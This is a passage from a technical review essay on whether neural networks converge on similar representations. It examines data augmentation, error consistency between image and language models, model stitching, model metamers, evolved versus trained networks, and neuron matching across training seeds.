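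A simpler possible explanation is that all the angles are measured from the same unaugmented network, which alone makes them smaller than 90 degrees. If augmentation had no systematic effect and three training runs ended up equally far apart by chance, they would form an equilateral triangle, with angles of 60 degrees, or somewhat more in a curved space like this one. If each augmentation instead had a strong effect in an unrelated direction, the angles would approach 90 degrees. The measured angles lie between these two cases. Chance differences between runs could plausibly matter here because the augmentations were mild. The noise covering the whole image, for example, had levels of only 0.01 to 0.04. Measuring the angle between two unaugmented runs, as seen from a third, would show how much of the apparent similarity comes from the shared starting point.

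Differences among the angles are better evidence than their overall level, since every pair of augmentation types shares that starting point. Related types, such as the geometric alterations, tended to form groups. For each pair of types, He and colleagues also combined the networks trained with them by averaging their predicted probabilities. Pairs with wider angles tended to improve more on the average accuracy of their members. This suggests that the differences measured by the angles affect which answers the networks give, although a correlation across pairs can't show that they cause the gains.

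Augmentation affected some images more than others. When only 3% of the training images were turned grey, the images whose representations moved most in an early part of the network tended to share simple properties, such as bright backgrounds and diagonal edges. There was no obvious pattern near the output. In the large residual networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, background colour also dominated the layers that differed between seeds.

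The evidence comes mainly from small networks and 32-by-32-pixel images. He and colleagues repeated the patch-noise experiment with four architectures, and tested blanked-out squares on a network pretrained and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, with similar results. They did not study language, large models or learned augmentation policies. For wide layers, they kept only the 1,000 directions with the most variance, which preserved at least 75% of the total, so they would have missed differences in the remaining directions.

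### Divergence or a different task?

One can argue that none of this contradicts convergence, because networks trained with different augmentations have learned different tasks. Huh and colleagues' derivation for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis supports this argument. The similarity between two observations in that derivation depends on how often they occur together. For a method like SimCLR, this depends on augmentation, because the pairs are altered versions of one image. If one network's pairs always have the same colours and another's often don't, the probabilities differ, so the theory predicts that the two networks will learn different kernels even with unlimited data.

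The results do count against the broader claim that all well-performing networks represent the world alike, if performance is measured by ImageNet accuracy. Huh and colleagues can reply that their hypothesis concerns models that do well on many tasks, and that ImageNet classification is only one. Burgert and colleagues' experiments on other kinds of images partly support this reply. With the same architecture and basic augmentation, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images more on texture, than networks trained on everyday photographs. A model that had to handle all three kinds of images would benefit from keeping every cue, and engineers could not safely train it to ignore any of them.

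But treating every change of augmentation as a change of task makes the hypothesis harder to test. Developers rarely use identical training recipes, so almost any difference between two models could be attributed to a difference in task. The hypothesis is more informative if it predicts that the effects of such choices shrink as models become more capable. The greater use of shape in CLIP and DINOv2 is compatible with that prediction, but this shared behaviour does not show that their representations have the same geometry. A direct test would be to train models of increasing size with two fixed augmentation recipes and several seeds, and check whether the distance between recipes falls towards the distance between seeds of the same recipe.

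## Do models with equal accuracy make the same errors?

If one network identifies cats by their fur and another by their outline, the two should fail on different photographs, even if they fail equally often. Researchers can look for such differences by comparing errors one input at a time, even in language models whose weights are private.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that two classifiers label the same 1,000 photographs and that each gets 80% of them right. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of the photographs (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on correctness for 68% of the photographs by chance alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use Cohen's kappa to measure how far the observed agreement exceeds this level:

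κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, c_exp is the agreement expected by chance, and p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. If the classifiers agree on 74% of the photographs, kappa is 0.06/0.32, or about 0.19. Both are then wrong on 70 photographs, compared with 40 expected by chance, and each is wrong on another 130 photographs that the other gets right. Geirhos and colleagues call this use of kappa error consistency. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers themselves, but error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right, so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

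Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa also has a simple interpretation when the accuracies are equal. A kappa of 0.19 is what we would expect if the second classifier copied the first one's result, right or wrong, on 19% of the photographs and was independent of it on the rest.

Raw agreement is misleading at high accuracy because the models have little room to disagree. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy agree on 90.5% of photographs by chance, and would still agree on 90% if they never failed on the same photograph. If two classifiers with 60% accuracy agreed on 90%, they would share seven eighths of their errors.

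Kappa still depends partly on accuracy. If one classifier is 90% accurate and the other 60%, kappa can't exceed 0.29, even if the weaker one misclassifies every photograph that the stronger one does. Kappa is therefore easiest to interpret for models with equal accuracy.

### Shared errors among image classifiers

Early comparisons of image classifiers found that their errors overlapped far more than chance would produce. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared all 2,145 pairs among 66 ImageNet classifiers. They proposed that researchers had not overfit to the test images, despite years of testing on them, because the models were so similar. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. If two models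 agree at this rate and each has the average accuracy of 75.6%, each misclassifies about 69% of the images that the other gets wrong.

Some of this overlap could arise even if the models had nothing in common, because the formula for chance agreement assumes that every image is equally hard. Suppose half the images are so easy that both classifiers always get them right, and each classifier independently has a 60% chance of being right on each of the others. Each classifier is then 80% accurate, but the two agree on 76% of the images, which gives a kappa of 0.25, higher than the 0.19 in the first example. Blurry photographs and wrong labels would have this effect on any set of competent classifiers.

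Images that are hard for one kind of observer can be easy for another. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks with one another and with people, using ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes and the cue-conflict images from the test of texture and shape. On all three kinds of altered image, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with each other. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

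The errors of networks and people overlapped much less. On the cue-conflict images, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and a ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its developers modelled on the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. The networks' shared errors therefore can't come only from images that are hard for everyone. All sixteen networks were trained on ImageNet, so some of these errors may come from what they learned from that dataset.

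The very low kappa values between people and networks are partly due to a difference in accuracy. If only the shape counts as correct on a cue-conflict image, people are right far more often than networks that follow texture. With accuracies of 80% and 20%, for example, kappa can't exceed 0.12. Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison because the accuracies were closer, averaging 75% for people and 54% for the networks, so kappa could be as high as 0.56. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue-conflict images.

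Small samples also make kappa uncertain. In the example with two 80% classifiers, 1,000 photographs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.26. The experiments used 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes, and with 160 images the interval would widen to about 0.01 to 0.36. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier, with accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%. They also calculated confidence intervals for a later experiment that compared 52 image models with people. The gap between people and models remained, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten models by error consistency could have been the second best. Small differences in kappa are therefore poor evidence that one pair of models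 is more alike than another.

The early studies also used quite similar models, most of them trained on ImageNet labels. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 models trained in more varied ways, including CLIP and ALIGN, which had learned to match images with text. They compared the others with a ResNet-50, and most of their analyses included only models with an ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%. The share of images that only one model in a pair classified correctly was lowest when the two differed only in their initial weights. It was higher when they had different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and rose further with a different architecture, then a different objective, then a different training dataset.

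Among models with similar accuracy, those trained in more dissimilar ways made more dissimilar errors. ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN 75.5%, but combining their predictions raised accuracy to 83.4%, which would hardly be possible if they usually failed on the same images. A version of CLIP did better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on animals and other natural subjects. Even much weaker models could correct a strong model's errors. Adding models with accuracies below 78% to one with 82.9% raised the combined accuracy to as much as 86.7%.

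This study provides better evidence about large changes in training than about any single cause. Only two models had a different objective but the same dataset, and the models whose errors overlapped least tended to differ in both objective and dataset. Geirhos and colleagues also mention an analysis in which supervised and self-supervised networks made surprisingly similar errors. A different objective may therefore have little effect on errors unless the training data change too.

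### Shared errors among language models

Language models present stronger evidence against divergence. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted error consistency to multiple-choice questions so that different wrong answers count as disagreement. Their measure, CAPA, also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. It has the same form as kappa, but with

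c_obs = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o) p₂(o),

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average over questions of 1/(m − 1).

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models assign to option o, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they assign to the correct option, and m is the number of options. If both models assign the correct option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65.

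Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggests that replacing the transformer with a state-space model such as Mamba may not reduce the similarity much.

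In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

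More accurate models agreed more often on questions they both got wrong, even if they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer to 60% of these questions. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points.

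These results fit the prediction that models become more alike as they become more capable, at least in their behaviour. But the average pair still gave different answers to 40% of the questions that both models got wrong on HELM, and to 58% on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

Some of the agreement is between models that were not trained independently. A vision-language version of Llama and a related text-only model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For one model from Google and another from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. Evidently, models from different developers were not necessarily trained separately. Even developers who start from scratch may use much of the same text.

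Both studies also calculate chance agreement as if all wrong options were equally likely to be chosen. A wrong option that most competent readers find plausible increases agreement even between models that aren't especially similar. Mistakes in the answer key have an even stronger effect, since two perfect models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. As models improve, questions with either problem could make up a growing share of the remaining errors, which would make errors look increasingly correlated. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend, but hard questions don't necessarily have more plausible wrong answers.

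Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for wrong answers that attract many models. For each pair among 38 models, they use the other 36 to estimate how often two models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They then calculate how far the pair's shared wrong answers exceed the level expected by chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The excess averaged about 0.14 both for the group of pairs whose free-text answers were closest in meaning and for the group whose answers were furthest apart. Some overlap therefore remains after the correction, but it may partly reflect questions that are hard for every model, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate.

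Tieman and Markou also compared the models' free-text answers with a compression program. If two texts share many patterns, the program can store them together in less space than it needs to store them separately. After they adjusted for how often each character occurs, the excess of shared errors fell from 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most patterns in common to 0.086 for those with the fewest. The association held on all ten benchmarks but was weak, with an average partial rank correlation of −0.22. This suggests that models that express similar meanings can still differ in ways that affect where they fail.

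### Similar representations, different reasoning?

Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations may explain why language models share errors. *Convergence Without Understanding* makes this explanation less certain, because it reports that models with similar representations still reason differently. The study tested 16 models from 8 families on 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. It recorded every layer's activations at the last token of each problem, before the model began its answer.

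The main evidence is that the models' representations were more similar in earlier layers than in later ones. The study divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average linear CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

The low score in the later layers is weak evidence that the models reason differently. These layers prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies and may begin their answers with different words, so they could follow the same steps and still differ there. The study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two figures cover largely different layers. It did not compare the steps the models took to solve the problems or calculate the consistency of their errors.

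A probe trained on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly could also predict whether another model would, with 66% accuracy. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another. The study concludes that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. However, always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate, so the probe found little shared information. The 1.5% figure also comes from only five problems, which all 14 models in the main comparison solved.

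Average CKA was higher on problems that both models got wrong (0.959) than on those that both got right (0.897). It was also higher where the models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906). Both results are the opposite of what one might expect, but they come from subsets of the 800 problems, and smaller samples inflate CKA. For example, the CKA of 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved is almost no evidence about the models.

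The study's comparison of hard and easy problems is less vulnerable to this fault because the groups were of similar size, with 201 problems that at most four models solved and 224 that at least ten solved. CKA was 0.897 for the hard problems and 0.830 for the easy ones, and neighbour overlap was also higher for the hard problems. But this difference was clear only in science and misconceptions. It was almost absent in common sense and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones.

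### Untrained models and the faults of CKA

The study's most striking result is that its untrained models had a higher CKA (0.864) than its trained ones (0.612). But models of this size typically have layers of well over 1,000 neurons, and 800 problems are few for layers that wide. With 2,000 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, the chance level would be about 0.71, so chance could account for much of either score. Correlations between neurons lower the chance level, and trained and untrained models may differ in how correlated their neurons are, so the CKA scores alone aren't enough to tell which group is more alike.

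Neighbour overlap is a better test than CKA because its chance level is only about 0.006 for five neighbours and 800 problems, and outliers have little effect on it. The overlap was 0.592 for the untrained models and 0.435 for the trained ones, so the best-known faults of CKA don't explain why the untrained models were more similar.

Untrained models may still have quite different things in common than trained models do. An untrained transformer assigns a random vector to each token, and its attention spreads almost evenly over the text, so its activations at the last token largely reflect an average of the vectors in the problem. Problems that share many words have similar averages, whatever the random vectors are. Untrained models would therefore arrange the problems in similar ways without representing anything about their meaning. Trained models could be less alike overall than untrained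 ones and still have more information about meaning in common.

The choice of layers may also matter. The trained models' average of 0.612 lies between their scores before and after the decision, so it probably includes both groups of layers. In the layers before the decision, they scored 0.875, about the same as the untrained models' average. *Convergence Without Understanding* concludes that training drives models apart from a similar starting point. Testing this would require comparing the same layers before and after training, and removing the similarity caused by the problems' wording.

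### From errors back to representations

Models can make similar errors even when their internal processes differ. All the convolutional networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested made similar errors, yet they note that networks trained from different random seeds often differ substantially inside. The copies Mehrer and colleagues trained, for example, differed mainly in how they arranged the images within each category. An image's exact position doesn't affect the answer as long as the image stays on the same side of the boundary between two categories.

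Different errors show that two models compute different functions, but the internal difference may be small. In an example from Goel and colleagues, one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. The models choose different answers although their outputs are nearly the same. If many test inputs are this close to a tie, kappa can be low even for models with very similar representations.

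Errors also don't show how models represent the inputs that both get right. For two classifiers with 95% accuracy, these inputs make up at least 90% of the test set. Comparisons of errors need a seed baseline as well, such as the one in the study by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues.

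## Matching outputs with different internals: stitching, metamers and evolved networks

Researchers can test whether networks with the same outputs also work alike internally by joining part of one network to part of another, constructing different inputs that produce the same response in a network, or altering single weights to see how the output changes.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether the later layers of one network can work with the earlier layers of another.

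1. Take two trained networks, a sender S and a receiver R, and freeze their weights.
2. Keep the sender's layers up to layer ℓ and the receiver's layers after ℓ.
3. Insert a small new layer between them, the stitch s. It usually computes only weighted sums of the sender's activations.
4. Train the stitch alone on labelled examples.
5. Compare the combined network's test error with that of the intact receiver:

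stitching penalty = error(R_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ S_{≤ℓ}) − error(R).

The symbol ∘ means the function on its left receives the output of the function on its right. For the dog, wolf and jellyfish, a stitch that turns (b₁, b₂) into (b₂, −b₁) converts network B's vectors into network A's exactly, so the penalty is zero. It is also zero for networks D and E, whose CKA was 0.78, because a stitch can divide E's second coordinate by 10. Stitching also ignores activations that the receiver doesn't need. Adding 1,000 random neurons to a layer would lower its CKA with the original layer, but a stitch can give the added neurons a weight of zero.

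The stitch has to be simple, since a powerful one could learn the task by itself. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used a layer that mixes the activations at each image position but can't move information between positions. As a control, they stitched an untrained sender into a trained receiver. The penalty was high, especially in later layers.

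Stitching worked far better between trained networks. On CIFAR-10, Bansal and colleagues stitched pairs of networks that differed only in their initial weights, using several architectures, including a 164-layer residual network and a vision transformer. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. On ImageNet, self-supervised networks could be stitched into a supervised one with a penalty of at most about 5 points. For SimCLR and a supervised network on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points. Even the early layers of a network trained only to separate animals from objects worked about as well in a ten-category network as that network's own early layers.

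Bansal and colleagues concluded that such networks have essentially equivalent representations. Their stitching results are some of the best evidence for convergence, because they concern what a network can use rather than how its activations are arranged. But the conclusion assumes that networks with very different representations would not work when stitched together.

### Stitching unrelated representations

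In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested that assumption with coloured versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained one network to classify digits on backgrounds of random colours, so it had to use shape. They trained another only on plain patches of ten colours. They then stitched the colour network into a network trained on grey digits, using plain colour patches to train and test the stitch. The grey-digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own task. With the stitch at any layer, the combined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, although none of the images contained a digit.

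The stitch only has to map each of the ten colours to an activation pattern that the receiver classifies as a different digit. These patterns needn't resemble the ones real digits produce. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had suspected something similar in *Model Stitching*, after finding that late layers of small residual networks could be stitched into much earlier layers with high accuracy.

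Smith and colleagues also stitched larger networks and even replaced the sender with random vectors scattered around one centre per category. Each combined network in the table classifies the sender's kind of data.

| Sender | Receiver | Receiver's own accuracy | Stitched near the input | Stitched in the middle | Stitched before the final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | 60% | 58% | 62% | 74% |
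| Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet | 76% | 11% | 18% | 49% |
| ImageNet, ten categories | Birdsong | 78% | 15% | 25% | 88% |
| Random clusters | ImageNet | 76% | 5% | 97% | 100% |

The networks trained on ordinary and stylised photographs differ greatly in how much they rely on texture, yet the first row shows almost no penalty anywhere. The stylised network reaches only 56% on its own images, so the stitch in the second row could hardly have reached 76%, and its shortfall doesn't show that stitching failed.

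Smith and colleagues think the stitches succeed largely because the sender's representations form separate clusters, whatever information separates them. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the random clusters overlap. They strongly reject the explanation that the models share a model of reality, since it's hard to see what photographs, birdsong and random vectors would have in common.

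The birdsong result is almost no evidence about the receiver. Just before the output, the stitch and the receiver's last layer together amount to one linear classifier, so success there shows that a linear classifier can separate the sender's categories. The result with colour patches is more damaging because it held at every layer, though the task was very easy.

These experiments don't show that the networks in the earlier study had different representations. On ImageNet, random clusters and the birdsong network failed when stitched near the input, whereas the self-supervised networks succeeded at every layer. Clustering alone probably can't explain this difference, although Smith and colleagues trained these stitches only briefly and didn't tune them. A low penalty is therefore consistent with shared information but can't prove it. A high penalty is ambiguous too, because training may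 have missed a good stitch.

Stitching doesn't reliably show which of two representations is better, either. Bansal and colleagues improved a network trained on 10,000 images by giving it the early layers of one trained on 25,000. But Smith and colleagues raised a network's accuracy by stitching it to itself, so the stitching layer itself can improve accuracy.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses the similarity of the kernels in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to derive an upper bound on the error after stitching. However, a small error doesn't guarantee similar kernels, as D and E show.

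A stricter stitch might be more informative. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's normal activations in its later layers as well as its answers. The paper's conference version attributes the misleading results of Smith and colleagues to ordinary stitching, which does not account for the models' invariances.

### Inputs that one network can't tell apart

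An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a layer's activations the same. Suppose a layer outputs only the sum of two pixels' brightness. Pixels of (3, 5) and (8, 0) both give 8, so no later layer can distinguish them. If another network's layer outputs the difference instead, it gives −2 and 8. Every network that recognises objects needs some invariances, such as a change in a dog's position in the picture, but two networks may have different ones.

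Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made these invariances visible. They recorded a layer's activations A for a photograph, then started from random noise and gradually changed its pixels to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A′ is the layer's activations for the changing image. The network's weights stayed fixed. The result is a model metamer, an image that may look nothing like the photograph but produces nearly the same activations. In these networks, a match at one layer carries over to all later layers. Feather and colleagues discarded a metamer if its activations matched no better than those of randomly paired natural images, or if the network assigned it to a different category from the photograph.

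They made metamers of 400 photographs and asked people to sort them into 16 categories, such as dogs and clocks. People recognised about 89% or more of the natural images. Their accuracy was lower for metamers from deeper layers and close to chance, about 6%, for those from the last layers. This happened with all ten of the object-recognition networks they tested first, five of which had been pretrained on larger datasets. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. Two networks that recognised spoken words gave similar results, with metamers that sounded like noise.

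Feather and colleagues gave metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 to 28 other networks, which also generally failed to recognise them. Results were similar for metamers from self-supervised networks. Across 219 combinations of network and layer, people tended to recognise the same metamers as other networks did. Many of each network's invariances must therefore be specific to it. If the cause were something that all the networks share and people lack, only people would have failed.

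Training on stylised images didn't make metamers more recognisable, so a reliance on texture doesn't explain the result. Adversarial training made them more recognisable to both people and other networks, while training with random changes of the same size didn't. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of the invariances specific to one network. Even with adversarial training, people recognised metamers from late layers less well than natural images.

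Invariances may also differ from person to person. Feather and colleagues could not test this because their method of making metamers requires access to a system's internal responses. *MAME*, a later method, searches for metamers using people's perceptual feedback instead. Feather and colleagues argue that differences between individuals are not inevitable, since changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks.

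How much metamers count against convergence depends on which inputs the convergence claim covers. Two networks could arrange all natural photographs identically and still respond differently to noise. Metamers are therefore weak evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns representations of real-world observations. They are stronger evidence against the idea that networks have learned the same concept of a dog as people, because that concept should exclude static. The networks in the transfer test differed in architecture or training, so the test can't show how much a new random seed alone would change a network's invariances.

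### The same skull, evolved and trained

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks small enough to inspect every neuron. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates x and y and its distance from the centre, √(x² + y²), and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws a picture that shows its complete behaviour. Two networks that draw the same picture therefore agree on every pixel they could receive, not just on a sample of test inputs. Each neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture.

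One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the weights of the networks that produced the images and occasionally added neurons. There was no target image, but one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights to reproduce the skull, using gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, and the two pictures look identical.

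The neurons' pictures differ between the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it usually distorted the skull and broke the symmetry.

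Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. They hypothesize that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which takes up the idea, describes representations that are equivalent on observed data but differ under intervention, as the two skulls do when a weight changes.

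Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network contained the same orderly features as the evolved one, but spread across neurons. They looked at principal components instead of single neurons, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull still became distorted, while the evolved network's skull varied in meaningful ways. Results were similar for two other Picbreeder images, and the trained network was still fractured when they used a standard activation function.

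They attribute the difference mainly to the order of discovery. Symmetry emerged in the skull's ancestry between generations 20 and 36, long before any image resembled a skull, and later images inherited it. Evolution alone may not explain the difference, since in an earlier study by Woolley and Stanley, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when given a Picbreeder image as its target. But the evolved and trained skulls differ in search algorithm, human selection and network growth, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

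### From one image to a large model

Braun and colleagues chose their weights by hand, whereas the trained skull network got its weights from ordinary training. That is an advance, but it doesn't show how common such differences are. The target images all came from evolved networks, whose ancestors people had selected over many generations, perhaps partly because they varied in interesting ways. Comparing an evolved network with a trained one also doesn't show how much two trained networks would differ from each other, because they could converge on equally fractured representations.

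Training on a single picture also puts little pressure on a network to find symmetry, because the network can fit each side separately without losing accuracy. Language models encounter addition in many contexts, and a shared procedure would help in all of them. This is essentially Huh and colleagues' argument that more tasks leave fewer solutions, and Park's experiments with city coordinates support it in a simple case. Language models also use the same weights at every position in a text, which already forces some reuse.

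Kumar and colleagues offer behavioural evidence that large models are nevertheless fractured. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but not the words at given positions in a sentence. These failures are consistent with the models using separate mechanisms for the same operation, but don't prove that they do. Replacing words in a sentence also conflicts with the tendency to keep it grammatical, which could explain GPT-4o's failure.

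The later model, which does not make GPT-3's error, may have learned one general procedure for addition, or enough separate ones to cover the cases people try. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data could unify a representation, but expect fractures to persist where data are scarce, as in new areas of science. They propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and eventually far more, to see whether it begins to represent their common symmetry.

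## Neurons and dictionary features without a counterpart

The skull networks were small enough for Kumar and colleagues to inspect every neuron. In larger networks, researchers have to search for counterparts automatically. They run two networks on the same inputs, correlate each neuron's activations in one network with those of every neuron in the other, and keep the highly correlated pairs. A neuron without a counterpart may represent something that the other network lacks or spreads over several neurons.

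### One-to-one matching

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier similar to AlexNet on ImageNet, each from different initial weights. All four reached almost 59% accuracy. For each unit (in a convolutional layer, a filter), Li and colleagues looked for the most strongly correlated unit in the same layer of another copy.

Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. The first lets several units share a partner, while the second gives each unit a different partner and maximises the sum of the correlations. Both methods gave most well-matched units the same partner, but the second could give the rest much worse matches. In their example, one network might represent faces with six units and the other with five. The second method then pairs the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one, although both networks represent faces.

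Li and colleagues tested whether several units together could replace a missing counterpart. They predicted each unit's activations from a weighted sum of the activations of the other network's units, using an L1 penalty on the size of the weights to push as many as possible to zero.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 | Lowest prediction error | Error with the strongest penalty |
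|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The first layer mostly detects edges and patches of colour, and many of its units had nearly perfect partners. An average of 4.7 units from the other network was enough to predict a first-layer unit fairly well, and an average of 2.5 was enough in the second layer. Many units in these layers that lacked a close partner therefore had a small group of counterparts instead.

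The results for the deeper layers are harder to interpret. Even a penalty so strong that it probably left few useful weights did not raise the error much there, and Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. In the fourth layer, the error was lower with a light penalty than with none (0.42 against 0.48), so the fitting procedure may have missed better predictions. The evidence is therefore least reliable in the layers where the most units lack a partner.

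Li and colleagues also pooled the units of two networks and clustered them by correlation. In one second-layer cluster, four units from one network and three from the other responded to green objects. Some clusters contained units from only one network. They conclude that networks learn the same small groups of dimensions but divide them differently among their units. This is well supported for the first two layers, but much less so for the other three.

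### Matching groups of neurons

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced these clusters with an exact definition. Let z_x be the list of neuron x's activations over all inputs. A group X in one network matches a group Y in another if

dist(z_x, span(Y)) ≤ ε‖z_x‖ for every x in X, and

dist(z_y, span(X)) ≤ ε‖z_y‖ for every y in Y,

where span(Y) contains all weighted sums of the activation lists in Y, and ε is the tolerated error. In other words, each group must be able to reproduce every neuron of the other. To find the largest match, one starts with two complete layers, deletes every neuron that the other side can't reproduce, and repeats this with the remaining neurons until nothing changes.

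Wang and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. In most convolutional layers, the largest match contained few neurons, and in deep networks it contained almost none. Layers near the input matched better, as did some near the output, which have to lead to nearly the same answers in both networks. But even these layers had few small groups of neurons that matched on their own, so their similarity didn't come from individual neurons with counterparts.

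The definition is very strict. If the other network can reproduce 80% of the variance of every neuron, the remaining distance is √0.2, or about 0.45 of each neuron's length. With ε = 0.4, every neuron fails to match, and the measured similarity is zero. Wang and colleagues themselves ask whether the representations really differ or the measure is bad. A 2019 reply is titled *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*. Bansal and colleagues later found low stitching penalties, which also suggest that networks with different seeds share more usable information than these matches indicate, although stitching has its own faults.

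### Universal neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched for shared neurons in five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed, at each of two model sizes. For each neuron in one copy, they used 100 million tokens of text to find the most strongly correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other copies.

With so many candidates, the best correlation will often be fairly high even if no neuron is a real counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons of the other copies with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. They call a neuron i universal if its excess correlation,

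(1/4) Σ_m [ max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j′ ρ(i, j′) ],

is above 0.5. Here m runs over the other four copies, j over the neurons of copy m, and j′ over the random mixtures. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 met this criterion, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.2% in the small GPT-2.

The other 95% to 99% of neurons may still have had counterparts. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.35 would fail the criterion, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. The criterion also measures how much better single neurons match than mixtures of neurons do, so it could miss a feature that both models represent but neither represents in a single neuron.

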